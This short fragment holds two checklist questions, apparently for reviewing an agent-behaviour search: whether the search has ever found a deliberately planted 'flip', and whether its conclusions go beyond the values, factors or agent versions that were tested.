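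- Has the same search ever found a flip that somebody planted?
- Do any of the conclusions concern values, factors or versions of the agent that the team didn't test?
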